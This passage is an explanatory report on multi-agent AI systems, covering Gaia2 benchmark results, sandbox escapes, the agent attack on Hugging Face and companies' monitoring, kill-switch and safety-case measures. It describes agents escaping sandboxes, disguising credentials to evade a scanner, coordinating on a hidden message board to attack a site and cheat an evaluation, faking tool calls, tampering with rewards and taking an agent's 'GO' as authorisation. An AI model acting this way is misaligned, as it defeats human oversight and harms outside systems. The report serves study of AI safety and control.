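The stronger models lost the most. Part of GPT-5's loss may come from slowness, since the simulated clock keeps running while a model thinks. With less reasoning, GPT-5 scored 24.6% on the tasks with app agents. On a separate set of tasks with deadlines, its high-reasoning version scored zero, but it scored 34.4% when thinking time didn't count toward the clock.

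Froger and colleagues also varied how many apps had their own agent. When more apps had one, Llama made fewer errors in its tool calls and gained more from repeated attempts. Claude performed no better for the same number of tokens. One explanation they offer is that dividing a task helps only when the main agent sets clear goals and both sides report reliably.

An all-Llama team completed 8.5% of tasks, an all-Claude team completed 29.3%, and two teams that mixed the models completed 16.2% and 18.3%. The paper's text and table differ on which mixed team got which score, so the result doesn't show whether a strong main agent matters more than strong app agents. The mixed teams beat only the all-Llama team, although the paper concludes that mixed teams can outperform teams built on a single model.

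These models date from 2025, and a newer one did better in the Porchestra experiments, although on a different selection of Gaia2 tasks. The benchmark's verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts. It checks the changes agents make to the apps, but not the accuracy of their messages. The tests include no hostile agents, limited credentials or human approvals.

An operator may still want separate agents even when they complete fewer tasks. If the agent that reads complaints can't issue refunds, an instruction planted in a complaint has to get past a second agent and the payment server before any money moves. Gaia2 gives some idea of how much this separation can reduce the number of tasks completed, but the operator would have to measure how much fraud it prevents.

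## How AI companies combine the safeguards in practice

Kimi Agent Swarm, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code all let one agent give work to others. Their makers have published more about how these products work than about how they trained the models inside them.

| Product | Training the company has described | Product design the company has described |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Agent Swarm | Reinforcement learning for the orchestrator only, using PARL | Up to 100 sub-agents working in parallel |
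| Codex | Multi-agent tools in some of OpenAI's training and test runs, with no mention of Codex itself | Parallel agents, with limits set in the harness |
| Claude Code | Quality checks on Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments | Parallel agents, permission prompts and auto mode's classifier |

The training entry for Codex is based on a recent disclosure. When Zhang reviewed the public material in May 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had said whether it trained its agents to coordinate. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), about an attack by its agents on a site that hosts AI models and data, said the company trains and deploys systems of several agents that communicate through a collaboration tool. OpenAI doesn't name the products that use these systems or describe the reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of Codex's coordination comes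 from training and how much from prompts and software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published five days later, discusses training environments at length but doesn't discuss training agents to coordinate.

### Training in one harness and working in another

A trajectory depends on the harness $H$ as well as the policy $\pi_\theta$, so training raises the expected reward

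$$J_H(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi_\theta,H)}[R(\tau)]$$

for the harness that is running at the time. A new harness therefore puts the agent in conditions unlike training, even if its tasks stay the same.

Suppose the shop trains its agent with a separate notes folder for each complaint, then deploys it with one folder shared by all complaints. In training, the agent learned to leave itself reminders such as "order 1182 approved, just pay". After deployment, another agent can find such a note and treat it as an instruction, even though the agent's weights haven't changed.

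Anthropic and OpenAI have both seen habits carry over from one kind of training task to another. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had learned to do this in environments whose prompts included a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. OpenAI found rare cases in which agents without multi-agent tools communicated through unauthorised channels during training. It believes this behaviour began as a generalisation from multi-agent training.

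### Acceptable steps, unacceptable result

Companies designed many of their products' approval prompts and gates around single actions. OpenAI's staff used a model that could work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this model often kept trying when the sandbox stopped it, while earlier models usually gave up.

In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's instructions called for a submission on the public site GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox and submitted its results there. In another case, a scanner blocked an attempt that involved a credential. The model disguised the credential and wrote openly that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

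Approving actions one at a time failed because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

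OpenAI then replayed a small set of the cases that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses low in severity. It published no catch rate and mentioned no outside check. The severity ratings are also debatable. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it could, but the command timed out. If the ratings reflect only the harm that occurred, they are a poor guide to the harm the same actions could cause next time.

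OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the day its investigators linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity evaluation in which each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended them to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access. But the sandboxes shared a service for installing software, and the agents found flaws in it that let them exchange messages and reach the internet.

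METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents were on this message board and about 700 joined the attack. They were looking for ways to cheat on the evaluation. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Some of them were impossible, and the agents rarely gave up.

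To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran these evaluations without several safeguards that it uses in its products: the production harness, the usual system prompt, the safety classifiers and the model that automatically reviews an agent's actions. Its *chain-of-thought monitors*, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, covered many training runs but not these evaluations.

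Human oversight failed too. An OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who responded to an outage of the shared service in early July didn't know how significant that earlier activity was. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the evaluations. The agents had a new board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

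An approval needs proof of who gave it. In one exchange, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on.

OpenAI later estimated that the missing safeguards, the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt, could cut the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so it's unclear which mattered more. Even a reduction that large might not be enough for an evaluation of this size. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack infrastructure without these protections, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 10 that would, and one agent that gets out can help the others.

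OpenAI also estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitoring would probably be less effective in other incidents, because OpenAI used what it learned from this one to make the monitor better at detecting the same behaviour.

### Bringing the monitors into training

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. For models in its more powerful Astra class, it also monitors all other tool use.

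OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system first detects a problem.

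OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. With a fixed amount of computing power, a company that monitored everything at that rate would have to run about 17% fewer attempts.

OpenAI has also changed more of its scoring procedures to reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The agents in the evaluation had little reason to do any of these. Shi and colleagues tested the same remedy on unanswerable mathematics problems. In both cases, the risk is that a model will decline tasks it could have completed. OpenAI is also building training environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions.

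### What METR could check

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, so the account of how the agents behaved doesn't depend on OpenAI alone. They interpret the agents' motive somewhat differently from OpenAI, which describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and much less to steal answers.

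The agreement did not cover how well the safeguards work, OpenAI's planned remedies or how the behaviour arose in training. The hundredfold reduction and the extra day of warning are therefore OpenAI's own findings. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

The evidence also had weaknesses. The agents had researched how to falsify their own records, and roughly 7% of the transcripts contained some faked tool calls, all small-scale. METR had too much material to read by hand, so it relied for the analysis on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. METR found no case of these agents lying in their analysis but couldn't rule it out. A company that uses one model to monitor another faces the same difficulty.

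### Anthropic's single layer

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside organisation had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not need to break out of a sandbox. The models had been told in the prompt that they had no internet access.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had deliberately switched off cybersecurity safeguards to measure what its models could do. It concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It monitored some risky evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic also blames the models, which were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task and may have explained away signs that the systems were real.

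Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and added a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape the test environment. The classifier blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now confirm that the sandbox is closed and that each task has a solution. Their prompts must state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement like "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone misconfigures the sandbox.

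Anthropic put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments, where a policy could learn to evade it. The company modified this version to avoid rewarding evasion but doesn't explain how.

The quality of the training environments may matter even more than the classifier. Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in the spring. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Some had stayed in use because human reviewers mistook automatic warnings for false alarms.

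To test the effect of such faults, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, misbehaved less. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce behaviour like that seen in July. But Anthropic chose only faulty environments, so the result doesn't show how much a few faults in a normal training mixture contributed to the July behaviour.

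The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provided some outside evidence about Claude's conduct. It reported another incident from its own tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. But METR's independent review was still only planned when Anthropic described its new safeguards on 31 August.

### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to developing AI models, including training them.

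OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because models at each new level of capability behave in more complex ways than an aircraft or a reactor does.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team looks for gaps and writes a dissent report, which the team running the training must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants to store all agent records in a form that nobody can alter, which would address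 one of the problems METR encountered.

A safety case wouldn't necessarily have prevented the July attack. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed that it worked, so a safety case written in good faith could have wrongly relied on it. The guidelines' plan for handling new information might have helped more, because it calls for pausing every affected run when a discovery undermines a safety case. The internet access that staff noticed in late May would have triggered this plan, provided that they knew which runs depended on the sandbox.

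The guidelines give auditors enough access to check the argument, but the leaders who hold the vetoes all work for OpenAI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts the plan would be enough but thinks it would be far better than current practice if the company carried it out in full.

### How the paused training resumed

OpenAI had to pause training again in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The companies' main pauses in 2026 ended under different conditions.

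| Company and period | What stopped | What changed before work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Changes to training environments, for about a month | Each repaired environment had to pass a new review |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | A new classifier, though some environments stayed paused at the end of August |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
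| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | No internet connection for the models |

Even after the connection is cut, a model may find a way around the isolation. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes using the company's strongest models to attack its own containment. The reported findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks.

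In November, OpenAI introduced a central off switch for research, called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job gets an identification number, and jobs in which a model acts as an agent also need an approved safety case. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After an order to stop, the model can produce output for at most 35 more seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail.

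The switch works outside the code of individual experiments, so a mistake in one experiment shouldn't disable it. The 35 seconds don't include the time a person or monitor takes to decide to stop the job, which may be much longer.

### The case for layers and the objections

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes the usual argument for layering safeguards at each stage of a model's development: one safeguard may catch what another misses. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's behaviour, it relies most on sandboxes and monitoring. Once employees or customers use the model for real work, the model needs wider access, and its trained behaviour and the product's controls matter more.

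The September incident gives this argument some support. The network barrier failed, but OpenAI says a monitor detected the failure and the company stopped training. In July, the barrier failed during evaluations that had no such monitor, and the attack lasted for days. The incidents differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Much of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected to the terms OpenAI had set and asked for editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation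 Safety Board has after a crash. The commenter suggested that the law might have to require this.

OpenAI has since widened outside access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models and systems from the inside. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which goes beyond what METR could check in August.

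Critics also doubt that companies will keep safeguards that slow them down. California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI has nonetheless accepted some commercial losses. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described this as an ordinary product decision, because users would not have liked the model. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do with an unsafe but popular model.

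OpenAI acknowledges the competitive pressure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company paused training even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied similar standards. OpenAI proposes shared standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. It favours deciding when they apply by measuring how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for this measure, because they come from its internal code.

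Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Companies are adding monitoring and alignment training for this reason, but the hardest objection to answer is that these added layers can fail together. Chain-of-thought monitors work only if models write down what they intend to do. Anthropic found that some of its training runs had accidentally scored the chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. One such mistake could both worsen a model's behaviour and make the monitor less able to detect it.

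OpenAI's published figures cover the safeguards separately. To measure how well they work together, evaluators would have to run the same agents with every safeguard on, then remove the safeguards one at a time and in pairs. They would also need to test agents that know about the monitors, because the agents in July spent much of their effort trying to fool a scorer that didn't work the way they thought.
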